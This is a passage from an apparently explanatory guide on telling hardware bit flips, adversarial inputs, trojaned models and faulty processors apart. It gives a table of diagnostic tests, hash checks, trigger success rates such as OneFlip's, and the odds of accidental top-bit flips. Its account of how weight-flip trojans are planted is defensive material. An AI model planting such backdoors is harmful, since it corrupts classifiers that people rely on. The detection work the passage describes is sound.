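If the error persists, the company runs the same file on another machine and compares the file's hash with the one the publisher signed. A mismatch means someone altered or replaced the file after the publisher signed it. If the hashes match and the error appears on both machines, either the photograph is an adversarial input or the publisher's model is faulty.

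| Test | Flipped bits in the weights | Adversarial input | Trojaned model | Faulty processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat the request | wrong again | wrong again | wrong again | often correct |
| reload the model from disk | correct | still wrong | still wrong | may be wrong again |
| use another machine | correct | still wrong | still wrong | correct |
| compare the file with the signed hash | match | match | mismatch, unless the publisher planted the trojan | match |
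| ask a separately trained model | correct | often wrong | usually correct | correct |

The first column includes run-time trojans. The last test works because adversarial inputs often transfer between models, but a trigger depends on a response that someone planted in one model.

The company can also copy the suspicious sticker onto 100 other photographs and count how often it causes the same error. OneFlip's trigger worked on more than 99% of images, compared with at most 56% for a universal adversarial pattern. A rate near 100% therefore suggests a trojan, although a model can also learn to associate a sticker with a label from data that nobody tampered with.

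### Attack or accident?

Many faults are accidental. According to Chauvin and colleagues, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded the answers to as many as 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and nobody detected them for weeks. A slightly worse answer from a language model is hard to recognise. If every affected answer had been recognisably wrong, 18 test queries at the peak would have had a 95% chance of revealing the problem.

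Hardware can also corrupt data by accident without reporting an error. A failing memory chip may change a weight, and a faulty processor may miscalculate even when the weights are correct. Checksums of the weights detect the first fault but not the second.

When the weights have changed, the company can compare its saved copy with the original file to see which bits flipped. Accidental flips should fall more or less at random, so about one in eight would hit the top bit of an 8-bit weight. In Li and colleagues' simulated attacks on ResNet-20, all 1,000 flips did. If the company finds ten flips, all in top bits, the probability that this happened by chance is

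$$\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^{10} \approx 10^{-9}$$

A single flip is much harder to interpret, but its position can still be a clue. OneFlip plants its trojan in the last layer, which in a ten-class ResNet-18 has about 5,000 of the model's 11 million weights, so a random flip would land there only about one time in 2,000.

If bit flips keep recurring on the same machine, the company can ask the provider to move the other tenants off it and leave the classifier in place. Failing memory will probably continue to produce errors, while an attack by one of those tenants will stop.
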